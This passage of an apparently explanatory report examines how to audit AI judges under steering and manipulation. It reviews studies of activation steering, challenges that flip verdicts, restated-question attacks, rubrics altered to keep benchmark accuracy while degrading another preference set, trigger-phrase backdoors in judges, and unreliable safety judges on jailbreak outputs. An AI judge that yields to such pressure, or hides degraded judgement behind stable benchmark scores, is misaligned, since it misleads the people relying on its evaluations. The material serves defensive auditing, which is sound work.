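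Upward and downward differences between the two cumulative curves cancel in the mean shift but add up in W1, so W1 exceeds the size of the mean shift by twice the amount that cancelled. For Llama-3.1-8B with unfavourable cues, the excess is 0.010, so the distribution moved almost entirely downwards. For GPT-4.1 with favourable cues, W1 is three times the mean shift, so some scores must have risen and others fallen. Averaged over all answers in the set, the rises come to at least 0.04 points and the falls to at least 0.02, as would happen if 4% of scores rose by a point and 2% fell by a point.

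The gap can't show how many scores changed, because half the answers could have swapped scores without affecting either number. It also can't show whether the change exceeds the noise floor. The p-value for GPT-4.1's mean shift is 0.84, and an auditor would need W1 between two unaltered runs to know whether 0.060 is unusual.

Another reason to be cautious about these gaps is that the excess is exactly 0.010 in 12 of the 14 comparisons, which is hard to explain if seven judges produced separate sets of scores. The paper also gives the test set size as 2,700 questions in one place and as 40% of 4,500, or 1,800, in another. The researchers say they will release every judge's scores, which would let others recompute the table.

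The choice of cues also affects the averages. According to the paper, the favourable columns cover only the five cue types that raised scores. With all seven types, Llama-3.1-8B's mean rise on the full data was 0.07. The note about 96% of reviewers lowered its mean by 0.46, and a note describing the author as an LGBTQ+ advocate lowered it by 0.19. Leaving out those two types makes favourable cues look more effective than they were. An auditor measuring the effect of a kind of cue should include every version in the average or report each one separately.

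### The rule for choosing an intervention

Steering can be too weak to have any effect or so strong that the judge stops working. For each cue, Xu and colleagues looked for the intervention with the largest W1 distance from the judge's original scores. They considered only interventions where at least 93% of outputs contained a valid score and rho with the original scores was at least as high as when they put a comparable cue in the text.

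W1 would be a poor guide without the condition on rho. If a judge gave all eight answers in the eight-answer example a 10, every output would be valid and W1 would be 4.5, its largest possible value, but rho would be undefined because all the answers would tie. W1 would also be 4.5 if every answer got a 1, so it doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. A search for the largest W1 would also never turn up an intervention that only swaps the scores of A and H, since the swap leaves W1 at 0.

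The table gives the steering result with the largest W1 for each of six cues, all with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. The last two columns are averages over five random changes of the same size.

| Cue | Text: W1 | Text: rho | Steering: W1 | Steering: rho | Steering: validity | Random: W1 | Random: rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few earlier reviewers liked the answer | 1.66 | 0.51 | 3.43 | 0.58 | 94.8% | 0.31 | 0.95 |
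| The author is an extremist | 1.45 | 0.61 | 2.65 | 0.64 | 96.1% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| The claims lack citations | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.62 | 0.78 | 94.8% | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| Terser wording | 0.61 | 0.72 | 1.46 | 0.70 | 95.8% | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| The answer is unreviewed AI output | 0.59 | 0.76 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 100% | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Experts have refined the answer | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 98.6% | 0.14 | 0.98 |

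For the first cue, peer opinion, steering moved the scores eleven times as far as a random change of equal size. The most disruptive of the five random changes gave a W1 of only 0.49. The size of the disturbance therefore can't account for the effect. The paper slightly overstates this result when it describes the random shifts as at least an order of magnitude smaller. In its table, that is true only of the peer-opinion cue, and the other ratios range from about 6 to 9.5.

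A random change is also a weak control, because a model's activations consist of thousands of numbers and changing them at random will barely affect whatever determines the score. The researchers therefore ran a stricter control, replacing the change estimated for one cue with the one estimated for another. For peer opinion, this gave an average W1 of 1.38, more than four times the random figure but only 40% of 3.43. Part of the steering effect seems common to several cues, and part seems specific to peer opinion.

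In two rows of the table, rho is lower with steering than with the text cue, which the rule was meant to prevent. The researchers chose the settings on one set of questions and measured the results on another, so small misses like these are unsurprising. But the paper claims that the best steering result beats the text cue on both W1 and rho for every cue, which is wrong for terser wording and for expert refinement.

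### Whether the result is only a score shift

Xu and colleagues conclude from the validity rates that steering caused "a score shift, not answer corruption". The rates support only the claim that the output remained well formed. With the peer-opinion intervention, 94.8% of outputs still contained a whole number from 1 to 10, but a judge that picked such numbers at random would have a validity rate of 100%.

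Rho dropped to 0.58, which doesn't fit a simple shift. If every score had fallen by the same amount, rho would have stayed at 1, apart from the effect of ties at the bottom of the scale. For scores with no ties and a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a rho of 0.58 means that about 29% of pairs have switched order. The random change, with a rho of 0.95, corresponds to about 10%.

Some of the fall in rho may come from ties rather than from answers overtaking each other. In the bunched column of the eight-answer example, rho is also 0.58, although no two answers trade places. Something similar could have happened here. Llama-3.1-8B's baseline mean is 5.71, so if W1 reflects a general fall, the mean would drop to about 2.3, and many answers would have to share the lowest few scores. To tell reordering from bunching, an auditor would need the mean shift, the share of pairs that traded places and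 the share of answers with the most common score, which the researchers' table doesn't include. Either way, the judge's ranking changed a great deal, so "score shift" is an incomplete description.

The paper's appendix comes closer to this reading. It reports that, as steering gets stronger, scores stop reflecting answer quality before the judge produces any malformed output. Validity is then the last of the three measures to change, so a validity floor of 0.93 gives little protection against a judge whose scores no longer reflect answer quality.

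The condition on rho was also lenient, because its floor was set by a text cue that had already disturbed the order. For peer opinion, the floor was 0.51. One likely reason is that the note lowered scores by 2.46 points on a set of commonsense questions but by 1.03 on a set of biomedical ones, so many commonsense answers would have dropped below biomedical answers they had previously outscored. Under this rule, an intervention can pass by disturbing the order no more than another harmful intervention does.

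A later comparison in the same paper makes the floor look even weaker. When the researchers also varied the strength of the text cue, they found a version with a W1 of 2.18 and a rho of 0.58, which moved the scores further than the original cue and disturbed the order less. This version is a better baseline for steering because the two have the same rho. Steering's W1 is still 57% larger, so it keeps an advantage over text, though a smaller one than in the table.

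Because the study has only one original answer per question, rho here is calculated across answers to different questions. It can't show whether steering would change which of several answers to the same question the judge prefers. To test that, the auditor needs the within-question ranking measures described earlier.

### What the missing scores could hide

The steering results leave out every output from which the researchers' program couldn't extract a valid score. With the peer-opinion intervention, 5.2% of outputs failed in this way. The researchers defend the exclusion by pointing out that fewer than 3% of outputs failed for any judge and that the kinds of failure were similar with and without the cues, but both findings are for unsteered judges.

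With 5.2% of scores missing on a scale nine points long, the steered mean is uncertain by at most 0.47 points under the worst-case bounds used earlier, so missing scores can't explain a W1 of 3.43.

The bounds matter more for the small effects of the favourable text cues. Llama-3.1-8B failed to give a valid score in 2.6% of ordinary outputs, which makes its mean uncertain by up to 0.23 points, about as much as the whole rise of 0.243. An error that large is unlikely, because the failures were similar in the two conditions. Still, the bounds leave some doubt about the rise under favourable cues, though not about the fall of 0.853 under unfavourable ones.

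The paper reports a validity rate of 100% for every text cue in the steering comparison, even though some of this judge's ordinary outputs fail to give a score. The researchers had probably already removed those failures. If so, the rate covers only answers that the judge had previously scored.

### Reversing the change

For three unfavourable cues, the researchers kept the cue in the text and steered the judge the opposite way. They measured recovery as the share of W1 that steering removed:

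recovery = 1 − W1(after steering, baseline) / W1(before steering, baseline)

| Cue | Recovery | Rho with baseline | Recovery on held-out answers | Recovery with rho of at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few earlier reviewers liked the answer | 61% | 0.67 | 51% | 38% |
| The claims lack citations | 62% | 0.81 | 54% | 42% |
| The answer is unreviewed AI output | 52% | 0.83 | 45% | 45% |

Having a language model rewrite the answer to remove the cue's influence recovered only 9% to 15%, so steering worked much better than rewriting. The figures in the first column are somewhat too high, because the study estimated the change in activations from the same answers it tested steering on. When it estimated the change from four fifths of the answers and tested on the rest, recovery fell to between 45% and 54%. The last column uses a fixed floor for rho instead of one taken from a text change.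 None of the six steering results in the earlier table would have met that fixed floor.

Full recovery would show only that the judge was again giving each score as often as it did at baseline. Suppose a cue lowers the scores of all eight answers by one point, which makes W1 equal to 1. Steering then restores the original eight scores but swaps those of A and H. W1 falls to 0 and recovery is 100%, but A's score is now seven points too high and H's is seven too low, so the average error per answer has grown from 1 point to 1.75.

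The values of rho in the table show that the real intervention did not fully restore the original order, though it may have restored some of it. With the same three cues in the text but no steering, rho was between 0.51 and 0.76, although those figures may come from a different selection of answers. More direct measures of recovery would be the mean absolute difference between each answer's steered and baseline scores, and the share of answers that returned to within a point of their baseline.

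The researchers also tested the reversal only on answers that had lost at least two points because of the cue. In use, nobody knows which answers those are, so the operator would also have to steer the judge on answers the cue had not affected. *Breaking the Mirror* found a problem with this when it used steering to stop judges from favouring their own output. The steering prevented the bias in up to 97% of cases, but it made the judge unstable when its preference for its own answer was legitimate. An audit of such a correction also needs to measure W1, rho and validity on answers whose scores were never biased.

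### How far the findings extend

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which the companies behind closed models such as GPT-4.1 don't provide. Xu and colleagues studied activations in three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, but the W1, rho and validity figures for steering all come from Llama. The changes a cue caused in the three models were similar but far from identical, with cosine similarities of 0.47 to 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The researchers expect a correction developed on one model to work less well on another.

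Gemma may be a particularly uncertain case because steering its scores could also interfere with its knowledge of an answer's subject. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that several open models contain a compact component that evaluates answers. In most of them, this component was fairly separate from the rest of the model, but in Gemma-3-12B it was entangled with the pathways that carry knowledge about the world.

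No independent team appears to have published a replication of the steering tests by early October 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Opening LLM Judges*, in which Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) intervened on the activations of 41 open judges and found that preferences for an answer's position or length run through internal pathways that they could locate and switch off. This makes it more plausible that other biases can be steered. However, of these two biases, only length is among the steering study's seven cue types, and most of the verdicts Mukherjee and Sitaram studied were pairwise. They also distinguish between changing a verdict by altering a model's activations and showing that the model normally reaches its verdicts that way. Xu and colleagues likewise claim only that their intervention is sufficient to move the scores.

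*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) cites the steering study and uses a related technique to bring judges closer to human raters. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the human ratings fell from 0.565 to 0.352, and rho with the average human scores rose from 0.449 to 0.579. This distance is more informative than W1 over a whole set of scores, because Lyu and colleagues calculate it separately for each item, from the probability that the judge assigns to each possible score. An auditor with access to those probabilities can calculate the same distance between the judge's ratings of each item before and after an intervention. If the intervention swaps the scores of two items that the judge had rated differently, the distance rises for both.

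## Deciding whether the change is harmful

A large distance from the baseline doesn't prove that an intervention did harm. The baseline judge may have been wrong, and steering that removes a bias also moves scores and reorders answers. In the eight-answer example, if experts rated A the best answer and H the worst, the swap between A and H would correct the judge's error. Rho would still be −0.17, because statistics that only compare the new scores with the old ones don't depend on the experts' ratings.

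The auditor needs a standard other than the baseline to call a change harmful. Trusted labels show whether verdicts moved towards the right answer or away from it. Edits with a known correct effect, such as a planted error that should lower the score, show what the judge reacts to. The auditor can also check whether verdicts moved towards the outcome a particular party wants. These standards can give conflicting results. If an author hides a request for acceptance in a paper that deserved acceptance anyway, the score moves towards the author's target, but the verdict is still correct.

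### Counting harmful flips against labels

Suppose experts have labelled 100 answers as pass or fail, and a judge agrees with 70 of the labels. An intervention then flips 20 verdicts, 12 away from the label and 8 towards it. Accuracy falls from 70% to 66%. The harmful-flip share, meaning flips away from the label as a share of all flips, is 12/20 = 60%. When there are only two possible verdicts,

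change in accuracy = flip rate × (1 − 2 × harmful-flip share)

which here gives 0.20 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.04.

A harmful-flip share above 50% means that accuracy fell, but it doesn't mean that the intervention was more likely to flip correct verdicts than wrong ones. In the example, 70% of the verdicts were correct at the start, so flipping verdicts at random would give an expected harmful-flip share of 70%. The intervention actually flipped 17% of the correct verdicts and 27% of the wrong ones, so wrong verdicts were more likely to be flipped even though accuracy fell. The auditor should report both rates alongside the share.

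Two runs of the same judge have the same expected accuracy, so noise between reruns should produce equal numbers of harmful and helpful flips on average. For 12 harmful flips and 8 helpful ones, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.50, so these 100 answers don't show that the intervention lowers accuracy.

If the judge can declare a tie, some flips go from one wrong verdict to another, and the auditor should count these separately. For numerical scores, the auditor can compare the average gap between score and label before and after the intervention.

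### Challenging a judge after its verdict

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested whether judges reverse their verdicts when someone disputes them. The challenges expressed doubt, claimed that experts disagreed, or gave arguments for one answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each compared two answers to each of 100 prompts from the public benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Human preferences were available for 86 of the pairs. Repeating the question changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none.

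In the one-sided condition, every challenge favoured the answer the judge had rejected. In the balanced condition, the researchers chose which answer to favour without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half the challenges supported it.

| | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts reversed, all challenges | 49% | 19.4% |
| Verdicts reversed, claim about experts | 74% | 31.7% |
| Agreement with people at baseline | 67% | 63.7% |
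| Agreement after the claim about experts | 48% | 60.5% |
| Kendall's tau between system rankings | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Evaluation Robustness Score | 0.51 | 0.903 |

The one-sided challenges clearly did harm, since agreement with people fell by almost 20 points when the judge was told that experts disagreed. Dutta and Moharir also report that 64% of reversals, over all three kinds of challenge, were harmful. But 68% of baseline verdicts were correct, so random reversals would have been harmful 68% of the time. The 64% figure is consistent with the reported reversal rates, which were slightly higher for wrong verdicts (54%) than for correct ones (45%).

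Balancing alone can't account for the drop in the reversal rate from 49% with one-sided challenges to 19.4% with balanced ones. The one-sided challenges all opposed the judge's verdict. About half the balanced ones did too, so they should have reversed about half of the verdicts they opposed. The published rates imply that balanced challenges reversed only about 18% of the verdicts they opposed and about 21% of those they supported. Something else must have differed between the two conditions, perhaps the wording or the choice of pairs. The baseline agreement figures also differ by more than the 1% rerun rate can explain.

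Unlike the one-sided condition, the balanced condition shows whether challenges steer judges towards the favoured answer or merely make them inconsistent. When every challenge favours the rejected answer, any reversal counts as a move towards the favoured answer. In the balanced condition, verdicts matched the favoured answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request. The challenges made the judges change their verdicts without steering them towards either answer.

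Comparing only the first and last verdicts can miss changes that occur in between. In a test on 59 verdicts, the judges received all three challenges in sequence. The share of verdicts that differed from the baseline was 10.2% after the expression of doubt, 39.0% after the claim about experts and 18.6% after the arguments. Of the 27 verdicts that changed at least once, only 11 differed from the baseline at the end, so a comparison of the first and last verdicts would have missed 16 of the 27.

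The ranking result is weaker than the tau of 0.50 suggests. It covers eight entries, two of which combined answers from unidentified systems, and the effect was smaller among the six named ones. In the balanced condition, those six kept their order when the researchers pooled the challenges. When they analyzed each kind of challenge separately, only one or two of the 15 pairs of systems switched order.

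### What the Evaluation Robustness Score measures

Dutta and Moharir combine two of their results into a single score:

Evaluation Robustness Score = 1 − ½ (PS + DS)

PS is the share of verdicts reversed. DS is the increase, relative to the neutral request, in the share of verdicts that match the favoured answer, with negative values counted as zero. In the balanced condition, PS is 0.194 and DS is 0, so the score is 0.903. In the one-sided condition, every reversal moves the verdict to the favoured answer, so PS and DS are both 0.49 and the score is 0.51.

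These two scores have different ranges. One-sided challenges can produce any score from 0 to 1, but with balanced challenges the score can't fall below about 0.5. A judge that always adopted the favoured answer would score 0.5, because it would reverse half its verdicts and match that answer 50 percentage points more often. A judge that reversed every verdict, whatever the challenge favoured, would also score 0.5. The weights are a choice too. The score doesn't use the labels, so it would fall even if a judge corrected all its mistakes when challenged and kept all its correct verdicts. The Evaluation Robustness Score therefore measures how easily verdicts change, and the auditor still needs the labels to find out whether the changes are harmful.

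### Edits with a known correct effect

A judge's verdict should change only when an edit alters the quality of the answer. Invariance is the share of harmless edits (those that leave quality unchanged) after which the verdict stays the same, and sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits (those that alter quality) after which it changes. The auditor needs to measure both, because a judge that gives every answer a 6 has perfect invariance and no sensitivity. If the auditor tests only harmless edits, an intervention that pushes scores closer together can look like an improvement.

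*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how seven judges responded to edits that change a claim's meaning and to edits that don't. The judges had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. In the invented claim "The drug may ease pain in older patients", replacing "older patients" with "all patients" widens the scope, and deleting "may" makes the claim stronger. Either edit could take a justified claim beyond its evidence. A change of format, tone or word order should not affect the verdict.

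Three annotators independently labelled 478 edited sentences without knowing which version was the edit. The researchers kept the edits that most annotators thought had the intended effect, and dropped any type of edit on which the annotators agreed too rarely. This left 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones. Each language-model judge gave a grade, and the researchers chose a cut-off at which at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged.

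| Judge | Changed verdict after harmless edits | After wider scope | After stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 9.4% | 47.4% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.2% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.2% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.4% | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 2.1% | 23.9% | 10.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.1% | 9.5% | 9.2% |

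On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of harmless edits and 31.9% of meaningful ones, so they missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. They detected the removal of a hedge such as "may" only 21% of the time. The harmless edits also provide a baseline for random variation. Claude Haiku gave the same grade on a repeat only 41% of the time, but random variation would affect both kinds of edit, so it can't explain the gap between the 8.3% rate for harmless edits and the rates for meaningful ones.

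The invariance figures are probably too favourable. Judges are known to react to length, but the researchers excluded padding and added detail because the annotators couldn't agree on whether these changed a sentence's claim. According to the paper's abstract, scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a writer is told to be accurate, but the results section lists those effects as not measured.

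An auditor tests the baseline judge and the altered judge on the same edits. If invariance stays the same and sensitivity falls, the intervention has made the judge worse at its task. The auditor can show this without knowing the correct score for any original answer.

### Adding damage in steps

Auditors can also increase the damage gradually and check that the judge responds. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, added increasing amounts of noise to the data that GPT-5-mini had to label, with five repetitions at each level. They then fitted a straight line:

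performance = β₀ + β₁ × noise

In a one-sided test, the slope β₁ was significantly below zero on all four text collections, where the noise consisted of dropped words and typing errors. On numerical tables, it was significantly below zero for only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 regression tasks.

Khomiakov and Frellsen treat a flat response as a warning that the model may be relying on shortcuts or memorised data. Some of the flat responses may instead reflect low accuracy, which was generally lower on those tasks, because a model already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. A slope that isn't significant also doesn't prove that the model is insensitive. These were labelling tasks, so the percentages don't carry over to judges that score answers.

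Planting errors in answers can also show whether an intervention has made a judge penalize errors less. Suppose an auditor plants zero, one, two or three errors in a set of answers, and the baseline judge gives average scores of 8, 6, 4 and 2, a slope of −2 points per error. After the intervention, the averages are 8, 8, 7 and 7, a slope of −0.4. The judge now deducts a fifth as much per error on average. Its average for answers without planted errors is still 8, so a test using only those answers would have shown no change.

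### Scoring against a false reference answer

When a judge grades answers against a reference, the auditor can edit the reference instead of the answer. A correct answer should pass with the true reference and fail with a false one. If it passes with both, the judge probably isn't comparing it with the reference.

*Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) used this test to detect submissions that restated the question without answering it. The researchers took 600 questions from six public collections and gave seven judges a correct answer, a wrong answer and a restatement for each. With the true reference alone, o1 accepted 99.8% of the restatements. When the researchers added the false reference and flagged any submission that o1 accepted under both, its F1 score for detecting restatements was also 99.8% (F1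 combines the share of restatements caught with the share of flags that were right). o1 accepted 98.5% of correct answers both before and after this change.

Weaker judges did much worse. GPT-3.5-turbo's F1 score was 56.4%. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 20.2% of correct answers, down from 89.3%, so the test did more harm than good for that judge.

The instructions to the judges make even the good results hard to interpret. Under the standard prompt, the judge had to output 1 if the input "aligns with the question". A restated question does align with the question, so a judge that accepted it may have been following instructions. Under the false-reference prompt, the judge even had to output 1 for a rephrased question. That wording makes restatements easy to detect, but the results don't show how well the test would catch other kinds of manipulation. An auditor should use a prompt that mentions only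 the reference, and try several false references in case one happens to fit the answer.

### Movement towards a party's target

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a manipulation produces the outcome the attacker wanted. Papers define that outcome differently, so their rates are rarely comparable.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes RobustJudge, a testing framework built around answers that people had confirmed were bad. An attack on a judge that gives scores counts as successful if it raises the bad answer's score, while an attack on a judge that compares pairs must make the judge prefer the bad answer to the reference answer. Li and colleagues point out that a higher score may not change any decision, and they measure the size of the increase separately.

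They describe the attacker's goal as getting the highest possible score, which is much harder than raising the score at all. In the eight-answer example, the uniform rise would have a success rate of 100% if any rise counts, but only 12.5% if the answer has to reach 10. An auditor should choose the definition of success that matches the decision at stake, such as crossing a pass mark or entering the top 30%.

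An attack's measured success rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose a judge compares 100 bad answers with good ones and wrongly prefers the bad answer in 10 pairs before any attack. Under attack, it prefers the bad answer in those 10 pairs and in 30 more. The success rate is 40% if all pairs are counted, or 33% if only the 90 pairs the judge originally got right are counted. The attack accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points in the first figure.

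The amount to subtract depends on the definition of success:

| What counts as success | Rate to subtract |
|---|---|
| A bad answer's score rises | Share of scores that rise on a rerun, or with neutral text added |
| The judge prefers a bad answer to a good one | Share of pairs in which it already did so |
| The judge accepts a non-answer as correct | Share of ordinary wrong answers it accepts |
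| The verdict matches the answer that a challenge favours | Share that match it after a neutral request |

If 30% of scores change on a rerun and half of those go up, an attack that does nothing will have a 15% success rate under the first definition. If a judge was trained to react to a trigger phrase, as in the *BadJudge* experiments, its score needs to be compared with its score for the same text without the trigger, and with an untampered judge's score for the text with the trigger.

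Liu and colleagues report the success rate of restated questions without subtracting anything. Readers can use their other results to calculate what share of ordinary wrong answers each judge accepted, to within about 0.2 points.

| Judge | Restated questions accepted | Ordinary wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.8% | 0.8% | 99.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 0.6% | 97.6 |
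| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 1.2% | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.2% | 83.6% | 3.6 |
| Gemma-12B | 80.2% | 2.2% | 78.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.7% | 10.5% | 67.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.8% | 2.8% | 59.0 |

The attack has its fourth-highest success rate on Llama, but Llama accepted almost as many ordinary wrong answers as restatements. It is generally poor at marking answers, so a defence against manipulation would hardly help. The researchers counted Llama's occasional missing verdicts as errors, which may slightly inflate both rates.

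### Harm confined to one group of items

An average can hide serious harm to a small group. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, the researchers looked for rubrics that would maintain a judge's accuracy on a benchmark while lowering it on a second set of human preferences, the target. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-14B on four pairs of data sets. The last column shows its accuracy with rubrics that the researchers generated without performance feedback.

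| Data sets | Benchmark, original → altered | Target, original → altered | Target, undirected rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real (helpfulness) | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 57.2% |
| Ultra-Creative (helpfulness) | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 56.2% |
| SafeRLHF-RMB (harmlessness) | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 80.2% |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 67.7% |

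On SafeRLHF-RMB, benchmark accuracy rose by 2 points while target accuracy fell by 27.9 points, to little better than chance. If 90% of the items in use resembled the benchmark and 10% resembled the target, overall accuracy would fall only from 70% to 69%.

The undirected rewrites, which serve as a control, lowered target accuracy in all four cases, by 2.1 to 4.7 points. For the two helpfulness targets, that is at least about half the loss from the deliberately altered rubric. An operator who rewords a rubric in good faith could therefore do similar harm without noticing. Reading the new rubric wouldn't necessarily help, because people and language models both preferred the altered rubrics to the originals in blind comparisons.

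The harm also spread to models trained on the altered judge's preferences. On benchmark prompts, where the judge had kept its accuracy, these models won 43.1% of comparisons on helpfulness and 33.7% on harmlessness against models trained with the original rubric. A judge can therefore keep its benchmark accuracy while its preferences become worse for training.

Checking the altered rubric on a second benchmark reduced the loss on Ultra-Real from 9.5 points to 4.3 but left the 27.9-point loss on SafeRLHF-RMB unchanged. The auditor should therefore report accuracy and harmful flips separately for each kind of material the judge will handle. How close the decision was also matters, since in Dutta and Moharir's one-sided condition the reversal rate was 43% for pairs on which the two judges had originally agreed and 75% for the rest.

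Small groups give uncertain results. If eight verdicts in a group of 50 flip away from the label and three flip towards it, accuracy falls by 10 points, but McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.23. The auditor should apply Holm's method across the groups and collect more labels for any group where a loss of accuracy would have serious consequences.

### Judges that fail on attacked text

Developers often validate a safety judge on ordinary outputs and then use it to measure attacks on chatbots. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer from the chatbot, as decided by the judge. If the judge makes more mistakes on the strange text that attacks produce, the success rate will be wrong even though nobody targeted the judge.

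*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on outputs from four chatbots under five kinds of attack. A judge called StrongREJECT had flagged every output as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper gives the right counts but swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.) Four other judges assessed 2,746 of the outputs, half of them harmful. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one passage and 53% in another, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

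Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. One judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful output from Llama-3.1-8B above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Random scores would give 50%.

The comparison with a coin toss applies only to outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, because the researchers labelled no others. These are the hard cases that remain after the obvious refusals have been removed. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 outputs, of which 300 are harmful, and flags all 300 plus 300 harmless ones. It is right about 97% of all the outputs, but only 50% of those it flagged. Any other judge that made the same mistakes would also score 50% on the flagged outputs.

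However, those cases determine the attack success rate. In this example, the judge would flag 600 attacks as successful when only 300 were. The researchers correct for this by multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction. The correction accounts only for false alarms, because nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT had judged safe.

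A judge's validation on ordinary text may not hold under an intervention. People should label a new sample of outputs from the intervention, including some that the judge passed.

### When labels are noisy or missing

A sceptic could object that trusted labels are often wrong, and that an audit based on them only replaces one doubtful standard with another. For random errors, the damage is limited and predictable. If a share e of pass-or-fail labels is wrong, regardless of the judge's verdict, then

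measured change in accuracy = true change × (1 − 2e)

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a true fall of 10 points looks like a fall of 8. The harmful-flip share also moves towards 50%, so a true share of 64% would look like 61%. Random errors therefore make harm look smaller and make it harder to detect, but they don't make it look like an improvement as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

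Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict the preferred answer from surface features such as length and punctuation. Given two answers, the programs picked the preferred one 55% to 67% of the time in four public data sets. (The abstract says five, but one of the five contained no pairs.) The highest rate, 67.4%, was on the human votes in MT-Bench. In another set, RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer picked the preferred one 59.7% of the time.

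If people's votes partly reflect a preference for long answers, an intervention that removes the same bias from a judge will reduce its agreement with those votes, and the auditor would wrongly record the change as harmful. One check is to compare the judge's accuracy with that of a program that chooses answers by length alone. Another is to compute the harmful-flip share separately for pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. If the harmful flips occur mostly in the first group and the helpful flips mostly in the second, the intervention may have changed how the judge weighs length, and people need to look at those pairs again.

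Agreement among judges is a poor substitute for labels. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously about a type of request but consistently disagreed with people. In the rubric study, a majority vote of three judges reduced the loss only from 27.9 points to 25.7, because the altered rubric misled all three in similar ways.

Without labels, edits are the better option, because the auditor needs to know only what each edit should do. People still need to check the edits, though. In Chen and colleagues' study, most annotators failed to see the intended change in 42 of the 288 edits meant to alter a claim, so a judge that kept its verdict on those 42 may have been right. Checking a few hundred edits still takes much less work than labeling everything the judge will read, and the auditor can reuse the edits after every change to the judge.

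## Choosing measures and alarm levels for a given use

A one-point rise in every score changes a published average, but it doesn't change which of four answers the judge scores highest. The auditor should therefore start from the decision that depends on the scores and choose measures that respond when that decision changes. Every use needs the validity rate, so the table lists it only where it needs special treatment.

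| Use | Primary measures | Supporting measures | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published absolute scores | Mean paired difference | W1, share at the top score, bounds for missing scores | Readers take the level of the score at face value |
| Pass-or-fail gate | Flips in each direction at the pass mark, checked against labels | Pass rate, outcomes under the gate's rule for missing verdicts | Only changes that cross the mark have an effect |
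| Leaderboard | Tau between the systems' averages, range of places across reruns | Mean shift for each system | A shift that all systems share leaves the order alone |
| Choosing the best of several answers | Share of questions with a new top answer, recovery | Tau-b within questions, ties for first place | Comparisons between questions play no part |
| Reward signal in training | Ties within a group, spread between answers compared with rescoring noise | Accuracy, quality of the trained model | Many training methods use only differences within a group |
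| Routine monitoring | Sequential test on anchor items | Separation, share on the commonest score, validity rate | The judge and the judged system can both change |

### A gate with a pass mark of 7

Suppose an answer needs a score of at least 7 to pass. The table applies this mark to the eight-answer example.

| | Baseline | Uniform rise | One answer raised | Two exchanged | Scores bunched | Scores missing |
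|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that pass | F, G, H | E, F, G, H | A, F, G, H | A, F, G | H | F, G, H |
| Reported pass rate | 3/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/5 |
| Verdicts changed | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The uniform rise and the rise in A's score each change one verdict and raise the pass rate to 4/8. If A to D are flawed and E to H are good, as in the earlier anchor example, the uniform rise corrects an error by passing E, while the rise in A's score passes the worst answer. The exchange leaves the pass rate at 3/8, but a flawed answer now passes and a good one fails. The auditor therefore needs to count the verdicts that flip in each direction and check them against labels.

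When scores are missing, no returned verdict changes, but the reported pass rate rises to 3/5. If the gate blocks answers whose scores it can't read, the same three answers pass as before. If it lets them through, six of the eight answers pass, including three flawed ones.

The effect also depends on the pass mark. Bunching lowers the pass rate to 1/8 when the mark is 7, but raises it from 4/8 to 8/8 when the mark is 6. The auditor should test at the mark in use and repeat the test if the operator changes it. The test set also needs a realistic share of scores near the mark. The uniform rise flips only answers that scored exactly 6, so a test set with no such answers would show no flips.

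### Success rates and leaderboards

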